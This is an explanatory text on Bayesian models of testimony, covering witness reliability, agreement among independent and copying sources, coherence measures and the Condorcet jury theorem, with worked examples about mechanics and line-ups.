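# Inferring what is true from what people say: Bayesian models of testimony and of speakers

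## What a report is and how probability handles it

In philosophy, testimony means any case in which one person tells another that something is so. Examples include sworn evidence in court, a textbook, a weather forecast and a neighbour's remark about the buses. Speakers can be mistaken or lie, and listeners can misunderstand, so anyone who relies on testimony needs a way to get from the words to a belief about the world. Two bodies of theory describe how to do this with probabilities. The older one, the probability theory of testimony, grew out of arguments about witnesses and miracles and now belongs mostly to philosophy. The other consists of rational speech act (RSA) models, which come from cognitive science and describe how a listener works out what a speaker means by considering why the speaker chose those words.

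Suppose a mechanic inspects a customer's car and tells her, "Your brake pads are gone." She has to work out what he meant, why he said it, and whether it is true. He is using "gone" loosely, and might mean that the pads are too thin to be safe or, in that garage's slang, that they have a few months left. He may want to keep her safe, protect himself from a complaint, or sell her a set of pads. The thickness of the pads doesn't depend on what he said or why he said it.

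The customer can understand the mechanic perfectly and still not believe him. A speaker can also mislead by saying something true. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A listener who checked only the sentence's meaning and truth would find nothing wrong with it. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) separates the risk of being misinformed by accident from the risk of being misinformed on purpose. The distinction matters to the customer because better training would correct a mechanic's errors without changing his incentives.

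### Hits, false alarms and the likelihood ratio

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, here that the pads are too thin to be safe. A report is the event in which a source says so. The two are easy to confuse in practice, as when people write down "pads gone" but have only heard a mechanic say it. The prior is the probability the listener gives the proposition before taking the report into account, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards.

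Probability here measures a degree of belief. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2010) sets out the usual argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. In this argument, a person's degree of belief is the odds at which she would regard a bet as fair. If her odds break the rules, someone can put together a set of bets on which she loses whatever happens.

How much a report should change a listener's belief in a claim depends on two rates. The hit rate is the probability that the source makes the report if the claim is true, and the false alarm rate is the probability that the source makes it if the claim is false. The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the report is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. A mechanic who says every set of brake pads needs replacing has a hit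 rate of 1, but his false alarm rate is also 1, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his reports provide no evidence about whether the pads need replacing.

Bayes' theorem connects these quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The derivation is short. The probability that the claim is true given the report is the prior times the hit rate, divided by the overall probability of the report. The probability that the claim is false given the report is (1 − prior) times the false alarm rate, divided by the same overall probability. When we divide the first by the second, the overall probability of the report cancels.

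Suppose one car in ten of this age and mileage has unsafe pads, and the mechanic says "gone" for 80 per cent of unsafe pads and 20 per cent of safe ones. The prior probability that the pads are unsafe is 0.1, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The posterior odds are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. The report quadruples the odds, but the pads are still more likely to be safe than unsafe. Counting cars gives the same answer. Of 100 cars, 10 have unsafe pads, and the mechanic says "gone" for 8 of them. The other 90 have safe pads, and he says it for 18 of those. He is therefore right in 8 of 26 reports, or 4/13.

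A driver who had heard a grinding noise all week might start from a probability of 0.5, and the same report would raise it to 0.8. The two drivers disagree about the pads both before and after the report, but they can agree on how strong the mechanic's report is as evidence. This is one reason to keep the likelihood ratio separate from the prior.

Leaving out the prior is an easy mistake. Hartmann and Sprenger illustrate the theorem with a friend who turns up driving a Ford. The prior probability that he has bought one is 0.1, and the probability of seeing him in a Ford is 0.8 if he has and 0.05 if he has not. The likelihood ratio is 16, the posterior odds are 16 to 9, and the posterior probability is 0.64. Their manuscript prints 0.94, which is the result of applying a ratio of 16 to even odds (16/17). Whatever its cause, the error has the same effect as ignoring how few new cars are Fords.

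A harder problem is where to get the two rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses the example of a diagnostic test, where the likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Researchers can measure both by running the test on people whose condition they know. No one has done this for the mechanic, so the customer has to estimate his rates from what she knows about mechanics, his incentives and how people in garages talk. Her posterior is no better than those estimates. Much of the theory in both traditions consists of ways to derive the two rates from assumptions about the speaker.

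The calculation also assumes that she heard him correctly. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed handling uncertain evidence by averaging the posteriors, each weighted by how sure one is of the evidence behind it. If a bad phone line leaves the customer 90 per cent sure that he said "gone" and not "good", she should give 90 per cent of the weight to 0.31, the posterior after "gone", and 10 per cent to 0.03, the posterior after "good", which gives about 0.28. Even if she heard the word correctly, she may doubt what he means by it, and that doubt affects the false alarm rate. If he uses "gone" for pads with months left in them, he will say it about many safe pads without lying or making a mistake.

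### A second report

She drives to another garage, and the mechanic there says the same thing. If his rates are the same, can she multiply by 4 again?

Write H for the claim and R₁ and R₂ for the two reports. The probability of getting both reports if H is true is

P(R₁ and R₂ | H) = P(R₁ | H) × P(R₂ | H and R₁)

where the bar means "given". The last factor is the awkward one, because it is the hit rate of the second mechanic given what the first one said. Conditional independence is the assumption that R₁ makes no difference there: once the truth about the pads is fixed, one mechanic's report carries no information about the other's. The factor then shrinks to P(R₂ | H). If the same holds when H is false, dividing the two expressions gives the product of the two separate likelihood ratios. The posterior odds become 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, a probability of 0.64. If the second mechanic had instead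 said that the pads were fine, his ratio would have been 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, and she would have been back at 0.1.

Conditional independence means that the reports have no connection except through the pads, so one report can still change the probability of the other. Before anyone has spoken, the probability that the second mechanic will say "gone" is 0.26. After the first has said it, the probability rises to 0.38, because the first report makes unsafe pads more likely and unsafe pads make the second report more likely. If the second mechanic had read the first one's note and copied it, his report would have had a likelihood ratio of 1, and the customer's probability that the pads were unsafe should have stayed at 0.31. Most pairs of real sources fall between conditional independence and copying.

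With many reports, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, from an online guide to mathematics, recommends this for building intuition about the strength of evidence. In base 2, the customer's log odds start at −3.17, where 0 means even odds, and each independent mechanic who says "gone" adds 2.

### The speaker as a second unknown

So far the model has described the mechanic with two fixed rates. But the customer does not know what kind of mechanic she has, and his report is evidence about that too. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which quantities depend directly on which. Here it has three circles, one each for the state of the pads, the kind of mechanic and the report. Arrows run from the pads and the mechanic to the report because its probability depends on both. No arrow connects the pads and the mechanic, which means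 that before the report, she would learn nothing about one from knowing the other. This is because whom the garage employs does not affect how fast her pads wear. To complete the network, one gives the pads and the mechanic a prior each, and gives the report a table with its probability for every combination of the two.

Suppose half of all mechanics earn a fixed wage and the other half a commission on parts. Those on a wage say "gone" about 70 per cent of unsafe pads and 5 per cent of safe ones. Those on commission say it about 90 per cent of unsafe pads and 35 per cent of safe ones. (Averaged over both kinds, the rates are 0.8 and 0.2, as before.) The customer hears "gone":

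| Pads | Mechanic | Prior | Probability of "gone" | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | wage | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.0350 | 0.13 |
| unsafe | commission | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 0.17 |
| safe | wage | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| safe | commission | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.1575 | 0.61 |

The two rows for unsafe pads add up to 0.31, the figure from before. The two rows for commission add up to 0.78, so the mechanic's statement has also raised the probability that he earns a commission, which was 0.5. The state of the pads and the way he is paid were independent before he spoke, but now evidence about one changes the probability of the other. If she learns how the garage pays him, the probability that the pads are unsafe becomes 0.61 if he is on a wage and 0.22 if he is on commission. If someone measures the pads and finds them safe, the probability that he earns a commission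 rises to 0.88.

### What the two traditions share

Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, write the same inference as a general rule for understanding language:

P(world, speaker | utterance) ∝ P(utterance | world, speaker) × P(world) × P(speaker)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the probabilities, one calculates the right-hand side for every combination of world and speaker, then rescales the results to add up to 1, as in the last column of the table. The modeller specifies how probable each utterance is, given the state of the world and the kind of speaker. The listener then uses these probabilities to infer the state of the world and the kind of speaker from the utterance she heard. Both traditions model this inference, but they focus on different parts of P(utterance | world, speaker).

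Theorists of testimony usually take the meaning of a report as settled. If a witness says that the butler had a knife, they ask whether the witness is honest and competent, as in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model of partly reliable witnesses. RSA modellers usually assume that the speaker is truthful and helpful, and ask how she chose her words. The listener in their models considers what else she could have said and why she did not say it.

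Models can differ on how giving reasons affects a conclusion's credibility. On the plain Bayesian account, good reasons can only make a conclusion more credible. *The lady doth protest too much!*, by Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues, compares that account with an RSA model in which the listener also considers why the speaker gave reasons. A speaker who gives many arguments for a claim that hardly needed defending presumably expected disagreement, and the listener may start looking for reasons to disagree. In the experiment, people did infer that the speaker had expected disagreement. The data suggest that this inference also weakened the argument, but that result is less certain, and the paper calls for more experiments.

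### Where the theories come from

Attempts to calculate the worth of testimony are nearly as old as the mathematics of probability. In 1699 the Scottish mathematician John Craig published a treatise that applied mathematics to the credibility of the Gospel history, and an anonymous paper on the credibility of human testimony appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions* the same year. Thomas Bayes's essay came out in 1764, after his death. His friend Richard Price soon used it against David Hume, who had argued that testimony could hardly ever establish a miracle. As *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) recounts, Price replied in 1767 that Hume had underestimated the combined weight of independent witnesses, which can overcome a great improbability even when each witness is fallible. Price was right about the arithmetic. Ten reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio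 of a little over a million. But this calculation requires the witnesses to be conditionally independent, which an opponent can always dispute.

The other tradition goes back to the lectures the philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats talk as a kind of rational, purposive behaviour. His cooperative principle is that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. It includes more specific maxims: give as much information as is needed and no more, try to say what is true, be relevant, be clear. For example, a driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." She has not said that the garage is open, but her remark would be irrelevant if she thought it was shut, so the driver infers that she thinks it is, or may be, open. Grice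 uses the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it.

"Cooperative" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, because speakers need only share an immediate aim. Grice allows that two people mending a car together may each plan to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. A mechanic with pads to sell can be a cooperative speaker in this sense. Grice's maxims about truth connect his theory to theories of testimony. They forbid speakers to say what they believe is false or what they lack adequate evidence for, which comes close to requiring honesty and competence. Grice suspected that the rule against saying what one believes is false might not belong with the other maxims, because they apply only once a speaker satisfies it. Theorists of testimony start from the doubt, which Grice set aside, about whether the speaker does satisfy it. RSA modellers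 kept his idea of a rational speaker and replaced the maxims with a single quantity that the speaker tries to increase.

### The order of the steps

In a conversation, a listener has to understand a claim before judging whether it is true. The methods are easier to learn in the reverse order, starting with how to judge claims whose meaning is fixed, because two or three numbers are then enough to describe a witness.

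1. Weigh the word of one witness whose reliability is uncertain, then of several who agree.
2. Find out whether the witnesses depend on each other or on a common source, and discount their agreement accordingly.
3. Set the reports against the prior when the event is very improbable.
4. Follow a report along a chain of people who pass it on.
5. Stop taking the meaning for granted, and infer from the choice of words what the speaker meant and how much she knew.
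6. Allow for speakers who want something other than to inform: to persuade, to deceive, to be kind.
7. Deal with sentences that speakers do not mean literally, such as exaggeration and irony, and with general statements such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", which people accept although most mosquitoes do not.

Experiments are needed to find out how well people carry out these steps and whether language models can. Anyone who builds a system to store what sources have said has the same problem as the customer, and must keep the entry "the mechanic said that the pads were gone" separate from the entry "the pads are gone".

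## How far to believe one witness, and several who agree

The customer at the garage had to estimate the mechanic's hit rate and false alarm rate with little to go on. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann derive both rates from a simple model in which a witness is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A reliable witness always affirms a true claim and denies a false one. An unreliable witness gives an answer that has no connection with the facts, as if he had tossed a coin.

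She needs three numbers: her prior for the claim, h, and two that describe the witness. The reliability, r, is the probability that the witness is reliable. The randomisation parameter, a, is the probability that an unreliable witness makes this particular report, whether or not the report is true.

Real witnesses make mistakes, and few choose their answers by tossing a coin. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) accept this in *Formal models of source reliability*, but think the model suits a listener who knows almost nothing about how a source arrives at its answers. The coin represents her ignorance. Because she can't tell which kind of witness she has, in practice she treats him as partly reliable.

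### One witness

Suppose a detective thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a suspect, Forbes, was in a building on the night of a robbery. She asks a neighbour, and he says yes. If Forbes was there, a reliable neighbour would say yes, and an unreliable one might. If Forbes was not there, only an unreliable neighbour would say yes.

P(report | claim true) = r + a(1 − r)

P(report | claim false) = a(1 − r)

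Weighting the first line by h and the second by 1 − h, and adding, gives the overall probability of the report, which simplifies to hr + a(1 − r). Bayes' theorem then gives

P(claim true | report) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

The same report also bears on the neighbour. A reliable neighbour says yes only if Forbes was there, so the probability that he is reliable and says yes is hr. Therefore

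P(reliable | report) = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

If r and a are both 0.5, the hit rate is 0.75 and the false alarm rate is 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so the detective's belief that Forbes was there rises from 0.3 to 0.56. Her trust in the neighbour (her current probability that he is reliable) falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

She believes the claim more and the man who made it less because a yes is more typical of an unreliable neighbour. A reliable neighbour would have said yes with probability 0.3, the prior probability that the claim was true, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. In general, a yes raises her trust only if h is greater than a. Setting the second formula greater than r, dividing by r and multiplying out gives h > hr + a(1 − r), and so h(1 − r) > a(1 − r), which holds only if h > a. If h had been 0.8, the same answer would have raised her trust to 0.62. *Low prior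 probability and witness reliability* (2025) analyses in more detail how improbable claims affect a witness's standing.

### A second witness

A second neighbour, who has not spoken to the first, also says yes. The detective's trust in him starts at 0.5, because she learned nothing about his reliability from the first man's report. If she gives him the same a, his report also has a likelihood ratio of 3, and her belief rises to 0.79.

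Her trust in the first neighbour recovers to 0.53. If the claim were certainly true, the probability that he was reliable, given that he affirmed it, would be r / (r + a(1 − r)), which here is two thirds. If the claim were false, he would certainly be unreliable. Her trust in him is therefore two thirds of her belief in the claim. A third yes would raise her belief to 0.92 and her trust to 0.61, but her trust can never exceed two thirds, because an unreliable man says yes half the time. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested whether people revise their beliefs and trust in this way, and report support for the model.

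Suppose instead that the second neighbour says no. With a at 0.5, the two answers cancel, and belief goes back to 0.3. Trust in the first man drops to 0.2 and trust in the second to 0.47. Trust in the first falls further because his claim was less probable.

If the same man is questioned twice and says yes and then no, he can't be reliable in the model's sense, and his reliability falls to zero permanently. Merdes and colleagues point out that belief then returns to the prior. This is harsh on a witness who corrects a slip. If he says yes both times, the second yes raises belief only if an unreliable man might have changed his answer. Belief rises to 0.68 if an unreliable man would toss a coin for each answer, but stays at 0.56 if he would repeat his first answer whatever the truth.

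When the same man speaks again, the safe procedure is to go back to the original h and r and work out the probability of all his answers together. Putting the new values, 0.56 and 0.375, back into the formulas as h and r gives 0.74, which is too high in both cases. The formulas assume that the claim and the witness's reliability are independent, and after his first report they no longer are. Merdes and colleagues add that reusing the new values makes the result depend on the order in which the reports arrive.

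### Too odd not to be true

So far a has been 0.5, which suits a question with two possible answers. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) describes a line-up of n suspects, including Forbes, who are all equally likely to be guilty. A witness who is guessing picks Forbes with probability 1/n, so h and a are both 1/n.

After one witness has picked Forbes, the formula for belief simplifies to r + h(1 − r), the probability that the witness is reliable plus the probability that he guessed correctly. When r is 0.5, each report has a likelihood ratio of n + 1, so the odds on Forbes after two witnesses pick him are (n + 1)² to n − 1. The table also gives results for witnesses whose reliability is only 0.1, and the trust in either witness after both have picked Forbes.

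| Suspects | Belief after one (r = 0.5) | Belief after two (r = 0.5) | Trust after two (r = 0.5) | Belief after two (r = 0.1) | Trust after two (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A longer line-up makes a single witness's accusation less credible, but when two witnesses agree and r is 0.5, their accusation is more credible with a line-up of a hundred than with a line-up of two. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. In *Testimony* (2003), they write that several independent witnesses may inspire more confidence with a less plausible report than with a more plausible one.

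Two witnesses are less likely to agree by guessing when there are more suspects. In a million line-ups of a hundred suspects, both witnesses name Forbes 2,575 times. Both are reliable in 2,500 of these cases, one is reliable and the other guesses correctly in 50, and both are guessing in 25. In a million line-ups of two suspects, both name Forbes 312,500 times, and both are guessing in 62,500 of these cases. Both witnesses are therefore guessing in one of every five agreements when there are two suspects, and in about one of every hundred when there are a hundred.

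The effect is less regular than the slogan suggests. Belief dips slightly at three suspects before it rises. When r is 0.1, belief falls a long way and has only just recovered at a hundred suspects.

### Whether agreement can create credibility from nothing

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis made agreement among witnesses a test case for the theory of knowledge. He imagined several rather unreliable people who independently tell the same story. He held that their agreement makes the story highly probable, even though it may be improbable to begin with and each report alone may do little to support it.

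The model supports his claim. Suppose three strangers each have a 1 per cent chance of knowing the four-digit combination of a safe, and otherwise guess at random. When the first names a number, the probability that it is correct rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. If the second independently names the same number, the probability rises to 0.51, and if the third does too, it rises to 0.99.

Laurence BonJour drew a stronger conclusion from the example. He defended coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by the way they support one another, without any having to be credible beforehand. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) quotes a 1985 passage in which he says that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" of the witnesses. He thought that if they are independent and agree closely enough, the only explanation left is that they are telling the truth.

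Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that, according to probability theory, agreement between witnesses can add to credibility but cannot create it. He took "no credibility" to mean that one witness's report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. The report must then be equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the witnesses are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is still 1 however many of them agree. In the example of the safe, this happens when the chance that a stranger knows the combination falls from 1 per cent to zero. Erik Olsson drew the same conclusion as Huemer.

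Poston accepts the theorem but disputes its supposed implications for coherentism. He describes seeing a curious shadow in his young son's bedroom one night and thinking nothing of it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", apparently in play. A few days after that his daughter, who often pretended to see animals, said "Oh, it's a snake". Only then did Poston take the possibility seriously. He cleared the furniture from the room and found a snake. Poston argues that the theorem requires each report to be relevant, but doesn't require it to change anyone's belief before they see that the reports fit together. On his account, the coherence made the earlier reports relevant.

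The story describes how people come to notice evidence, but it's less clear that it gives BonJour what he wanted. If the prior probability of a snake was 1 in 10,000 and each of the three events had a likelihood ratio of 10, the first event would have raised the probability to about 1 in 1,000, which a tired parent would ignore. All three together would have raised it to about 1 in 11, which is worth a search. On these figures, each event was evidence from the start, and Poston had not registered it.

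Poston's other reply, in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021), replaces probabilities with a scoring method based on ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard. A set of accepted statements earns a point for each accepted hypothesis that explains an accepted piece of evidence, and another for accepting one of two rival hypotheses and rejecting the other. With a single report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" both score 2, so the report favours neither. When several witnesses agree, the truthful explanation scores higher. This matches BonJour's intuition, but the score doesn't give a degree of belief, and the tie comes from treating the two explanations as equally good. The detective's ignorance about the neighbour was different because she allowed that he might be guessing, which already made his word some evidence.

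Huemer later decided that his refutation had relied on too strict a requirement. Requiring independence was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but conditional independence excludes many others too. Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) requires only that, once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second be more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false. The table uses invented figures to show what this allows. The claim is true in 100 cases and false in another 100, and there are two versions of the false cases.

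| Who asserts the claim | Claim true | Claim false, version 1 | Claim false, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both witnesses | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| only the first | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| only the second | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| neither | 50 | 30 | 70 |

In version 1 the first witness asserts the claim in 40 cases where it is true and 40 where it is false, so his word alone is no evidence for it. When both witnesses assert it, it is true in 30 cases out of 40, a probability of 0.75, so their agreement supports the claim even though neither witness's word does so alone. However, the claim is also true in 50 of the 80 cases in which neither asserts it, so their shared silence supports it too. Huemer shows that this always happens under these conditions, and assumes that no coherentist would welcome it.

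He therefore proposes a different reading of "no credibility", on which a report doesn't change the claim's probability if the other witness fails to back it up. Version 2 fits this reading. When only one witness asserts the claim, its probability stays at 0.5. When both do, it is again 0.75, and when neither does, it falls to 0.42.

In version 2, a listener who has heard only the first witness should already believe the claim with a probability of 0.67. The first report still has some force of its own under any figures that satisfy Huemer's new conditions, because the listener's belief at that stage is an average of what it would be with the second witness's support and without it. This follows from the 1997 theorem if the witnesses are conditionally independent. Huemer concludes that probability theory alone doesn't refute coherentism, though he still finds it implausible.

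### Measuring how well reports fit together

A more modest claim is that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true. Testing this requires a measure of coherence. Lewis called a set of statements congruent if each becomes more probable given the rest. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives a counterexample. In one town, the students are exactly the people who like parties, the octogenarians are exactly the people who watch birds, and very few people are both students and octogenarians. Four statements describe a murder suspect as a student, a lover of parties, an octogenarian and a bird-watcher. Each is certain given the other three, so the set is congruent, even though hardly anyone fits all four descriptions.

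Later measures come in degrees. The overlap measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which is what the joint probability would be if the statements had nothing to do with each other. Olsson compares them on a robbery, here with ten equally likely suspects:

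| What the two witnesses say | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|
| both say Steve | 1 | 10 |
| both say Steve, Martin or David | 1 | 3.3 |
| one says Steve, Martin or David, the other Steve, John or James | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The overlap measure has its maximum value whenever agreement is complete. Shogenji's measure is higher when the agreement is on something more specific, and Schubert and Olsson take it to measure how striking an agreement is.

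Olsson proved in 2005 that no such measure can do what the modest claim requires. His theorem concerns two equally reliable, conditionally independent witnesses who say the same thing, with a equal to h, as in the line-up. A coherence measure depends only on the probabilities of the things said, so r can't affect how it ranks agreement on one of two suspects against agreement on one of ten. In the line-up table, the agreement on one of ten is more likely to be true when r is 0.5 (0.93 against 0.90) but less likely when r is 0.1 (0.33 against 0.60). Whichever the measure ranks higher, the ranking is wrong at some reliability. A measure can avoid this by giving every full agreement the same score, as overlap does, but then it can't indicate which to believe. Bovens and Hartmann had published a different impossibility proof in 2003.

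Huemer objects to how the theorem holds other things equal, because comparing two suspects with ten changes the prior probability of the accusation as well as the coherence of the reports. If we fix the prior of each statement, the proof fails. Stefan Schubert argued against earlier proposals of this sort that conditions strong enough to save the claim make it trivial. He seems to be right about the line-up, since fixing the prior and the reliability leaves nothing to compare. Huemer's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a measure based only on content gives the same score to two people who each say "Steve" and one person who says it twice, although only the first case is the kind of agreement that coherentists had in mind.

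Olsson and Schubert suggest that coherence is better evidence that witnesses are reliable than that their statements are true. In the line-up table, trust rises with every increase in the number of suspects, at both values of r, even where belief falls. Olsson and Schubert proved that in some kinds of case a higher Shogenji score always goes with more trust. The clearest is a group of witnesses who are either all reliable or all unreliable. If all are reliable, they make their reports only when everything they say is true, so the probability of the reports is the joint probability of the statements. If all are unreliable, and each statement's a equals its prior, the probability of the reports is the product of the statements' separate probabilities. The likelihood ratio for "all reliable" is the first probability divided by the second, which is the Shogenji measure.

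Suppose one witness says that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and a third that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. Each statement has a prior probability of 0.1. If the statements were independent, the probability of all three being true would be 0.001. But a robber might well fit all three, so suppose the probability is 0.01. The Shogenji measure, which is the ratio of the second probability to the first, is then 10, and trust in the group rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

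This connection also fails when the witnesses' reliabilities are independent and they say different things. Schubert considers three statements that can't all be true, although any two support each other. These reports lower trust if it starts high, because at least one witness must be unreliable, and raise it if it starts low, because two of the statements may well be true. Three unrelated statements would leave trust unchanged, so which set leaves it higher depends again on r. A detective who has values for h, r and a doesn't need coherence scores, since the formulas already take into account how surprising an agreement is.

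### Choosing h, r and a

The prior should be the probability of the exact claim the witness made. Even if the detective is fairly sure that a local man committed the robbery, when the witness names Forbes, her h is the probability that Forbes did it. Doubts about the witness's eyesight belong in r, and if the detective lowers h for them too, she counts them twice. Extreme priors can also outweigh the evidence. In simulations by Merdes and colleagues, listeners who began with a very high or very low prior and revised their trust as they went along nearly ignored the reports.

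Where there are records that someone has checked against the facts, they supply r and a. Subtracting the two formulas for the probability of a report gives

r = hit rate − false alarm rate

a = false alarm rate / (1 − r)

The mechanic who said "gone" for 80 per cent of unsafe pads and 20 per cent of safe ones has an r of 0.6 and an a of 0.5. Mechanics on a wage have an r of 0.65 and an a of 0.14, and those on commission have an r of 0.55 and an a of 0.78. In these terms, commission makes a mechanic a little less reliable and, when he is unreliable, far more likely to say the pads are gone.

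If r comes out negative, the source tends to say the opposite of the truth, and the model cannot represent such a source. Another model of Olsson's can, because its scale of reliability runs continuously down to consistent lying. But Merdes and colleagues found that being able to represent liars hardly helps to detect them. Their simulated listeners started by assuming that the source was about two-thirds reliable and that the claim was as likely to be true as false, then received ten reports from that source. Listeners who revised their trust by either model were about as accurate as those who never revised it. All did badly with a source that consistently misled them, because consistent lies look the same as consistent truth to someone who starts out trusting. Inferring reliability from what a source says is therefore a poor substitute for checking its past reports.

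Without a record, the detective can only try a high and a low value of r and see whether her conclusion changes. If h is 0.3 and a is 0.5, ten agreeing witnesses make the claim practically certain when r is 0.5, but raise its probability to only 0.76 when r is 0.1.

The randomisation parameter, a, is the easiest of the three to get wrong. Merdes and colleagues follow Bovens and Hartmann in using 0.5 as a default, and note that changing it can have large effects. In a line-up of a hundred, with r at 0.5, two witnesses who pick Forbes should leave the detective with a belief of 0.99. If she keeps a at 0.5, she gets 0.08. When independent witnesses give the same detailed answer to an open question and the calculated belief hardly rises, a is probably too high.

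The opposite mistake is to assume that a witness who is guessing is equally likely to pick anyone in the line-up. If Forbes is the only man there in a red jacket, people with no idea might pick him 30 per cent of the time. If *a* is 0.3 for both witnesses, the probability that he is guilty is 0.16.

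## Counting reports when the sources depend on each other

The detective could multiply her witnesses' likelihood ratios only because she took the witnesses to be conditionally independent. The best-known theorem about counting opinions needs the same assumption. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers and a group with an odd number of members, who each vote for one answer. Condorcet assumed that

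- the votes are conditionally independent, and
- every member has the same probability p of voting for the right answer, and p is greater than a half whichever answer is right.

If so, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

### Why majorities do better, and when they do worse

A larger group is more likely to be right because two added members correct a wrong result more often than they overturn a right one. They can change the result only if it was decided by one vote. If the group was right by one vote, both new members must be wrong to change the result, and if it was wrong by one vote, both must be right. If q = 1 − p is the probability that a member is wrong, the group is p/q times as likely to be right by one vote as to be wrong by one vote, but the new members are p²/q² times as likely to both be right as to both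 be wrong. They are therefore p/q times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overturn a right one, and p/q is greater than 1.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, and since p is above a half, a correct majority becomes almost certain.

| Members | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
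| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The last column shows that the effect reverses when members are wrong more often than right, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong. A listener who knew that the members were usually wrong could believe the opposite of what the majority said, but listeners seldom know this. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that without some evidence of the voters' competence, there is little reason to expect the favourable case.

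The table gives the accuracy of majorities before anyone counts the votes. Once the votes are in, only the margin matters, not the size of the group, as a formula in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds by p/q, and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. When p is 0.6, a vote of 51 to 50 has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as a single member's vote. The group of 101 is still right 98 per cent of the time because it rarely splits so evenly.

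Majority voting also works badly for very specific claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a panel that must judge whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, most members may say no, because the evidence also fits many nearby figures. A listener who uses likelihood ratios can still learn from the few who say yes, provided that even fewer would say yes if the claim were false.

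### A source who sometimes copies

Suppose the first mechanic's report has raised the customer's belief from 0.5 to 0.8, as it did for the driver with the grinding noise. The second mechanic has seen the first one's note. Half the time he copies it, and half the time he inspects the pads himself, with the usual rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The probability that he also says "gone" is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the pads are unsafe

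0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if they are safe

His report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 4 for an independent mechanic's report. After both reports, the customer's belief is 0.86. It would have been 0.94 if she had treated him as independent.

If he says that the pads are fine, she knows he didn't copy. The two probabilities are then 0.1 and 0.4. Their ratio is a quarter, the same as for an independent mechanic's disagreement, so the possibility of copying weakens only the evidence from agreement.

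Many partial copiers can still be convincing, because several of them probably looked at the pads. If nine mechanics have read the note and each copies it half the time, their nine agreements have a combined ratio of 1.5⁹, or about 38. Multiplying by the first report's ratio gives about 154. Ten independent mechanics would give a far higher ratio, but 154 is enough to raise her belief to 0.99.

### How many independent sources a crowd is worth

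Often nobody knows who copied whom, and all a listener has is a rough idea of how much the sources tend to err together. The usual measure is the correlation, c, between two sources once the truth is fixed. It is 0 if one source's mistakes have no connection with the other's, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. A crowd of n sources with the same correlation between every pair then has an effective number of

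n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

A hundred sources with a correlation of 0.1 between them provide about as much information as 9 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number of sources can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 10.

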